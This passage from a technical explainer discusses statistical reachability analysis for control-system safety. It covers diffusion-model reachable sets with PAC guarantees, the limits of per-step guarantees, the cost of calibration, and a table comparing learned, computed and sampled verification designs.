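Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, learn the distribution of states at each time instead of predicting trajectories. They use a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove noise from data. To test a state, the method adds a little noise and measures the network's error in identifying that noise. The error is small for states like those in training and large for others, so a large error suggests that the system can't be in that state. The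 estimated reachable set contains the states whose error is below a threshold.

On a two-variable oscillator, the estimated set and a reference set built from test runs shared 89 percent of their combined area, compared with 38 percent for an older method based on polynomials. The diffusion model kept the holes and thin strands that the polynomials filled in. For a six-variable quadrotor, the estimated set covered only the final horizontal position and altitude, so it was two-dimensional. The largest test was a chemical reaction spreading over a 64 by 64 grid, with two concentrations at each point, for a total of 8,192 state variables. In that test, 0.008 percent of the test states fell outside the estimated sets.

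The guarantee applies to each time step separately. With 80 percent confidence, the miss rate is at most 0.1 percent at every step. Adding these rates over the chemical reaction's 50 steps, as in the example above, gives at most a 5 percent chance of a miss during a run, so at least 95 percent of runs have none. Over the oscillator's 300 steps, the guarantee drops to 70 percent of runs.

For the chemical reaction, there were too few runs even for that. Sharing $\delta = 0.2$ among 50 steps leaves 0.004 for each, and the zero-failure bound then requires about 5,500 calibration runs with no misses. Huang and colleagues simulated 10,000 trajectories and set aside 2,000 for calibration, which is enough to certify one step but not all 50 together. The miss rate stayed below 0.1 percent in 491 of 500 random divisions of the data, which is good evidence that the sets work but not a guarantee for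 all 50 steps.

The form of the set also makes it hard to use in a safety proof. A zonotope has a simple shape, so a tool can check whether it touches an obstacle. The diffusion model can only test whether one given state belongs to the set, which takes 122 milliseconds with 8,192 variables. Showing that the set avoids an obstacle would require checking every state in the obstacle, which means verifying a large network or sampling again.

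Huang and colleagues also bound the volume of the reachable states that the set leaves out. For the oscillator, the missed volume is at most 0.055 percent of the start set's area by the end of the run. A small volume, like a small violation probability, is a weaker guarantee in higher dimensions, where the missed states could still extend a long way.

### What the combination buys

Combining the methods doesn't remove the weaknesses of both, as a comparison with plain testing shows. The 1,500 mountain-car trajectories used for calibration were complete runs of the closed loop. If all of them were safe, the zero-failure bound limits the failure probability to 0.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence and no set computation. The computed tube has 95 percent coverage, which allows the error bounds to fail in one run out of twenty. Using the largest calibration score as the threshold would also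 lower the certified failure chance to 0.2 percent, but it would widen the tube, and no other threshold could lower that chance further.

If the only question is how often this car fails under these conditions, plain testing is easier and at least as strong. The computed tube is worth the effort when the question may change. An engineer can check the same tube against a stricter speed limit without driving again, or against a new keep-out zone if the zone doesn't change what the sensors detect.

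Computing part of the answer also protects against rare failures in that part. For the hypothetical quadrotor with one bad corner in its start box, 20,000 calibration runs have a 2 percent chance of including a start from that corner, and a DeepReach round of 75,683 has a 7 percent chance. A learned set or predictor will therefore probably miss the failure. A tube computed from the whole box must include the failure if it comes from the known dynamics and controller, and the tool then cannot declare the drone safe. But if the failure comes from a camera that is dazzled only in that corner, the sampled perception bound will probably miss it.

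When the quadrotor starts from the moving truck, which puts it in the corner every time, the computed tube remains valid if perception errors stay within the calibrated bounds there. The other two designs lose their guarantee because they rely on samples from a distribution in which corner starts were rare.

| | Learned value function with a sampled correction | Computed tube with sampled perception or controller error | Learned trajectories or states with a sampled error region |
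|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | Tested with up to 10 variables; the number of runs doesn't grow, but the learned function may fit less well | Pixels drop out; the remaining state variables (2 to 4 in the tests) still have to be propagated | Tested with 12 and 27 variables, and with 8,192 for a set that has no simple shape |
| Horizon | Each run covers the whole horizon | Overapproximation and branching can grow at every step; tested for up to 90 steps | Tested for 4,501 steps with whole-trajectory scores; per-step guarantees weaken as steps are added |
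| Perception | Not covered if the controller reads the true state | Covered by the sampled error bound | Covered if the recorded runs include the real sensors |
| Rare failures | Usually missed | Covered in the computed part, usually missed in the sampled part | Usually missed |
| Distribution shift | Guarantee fails if use favours the remaining bad states | Starts may shift within the box if large sampled errors don't become more common | Guarantee fails unless someone can bound the shift |
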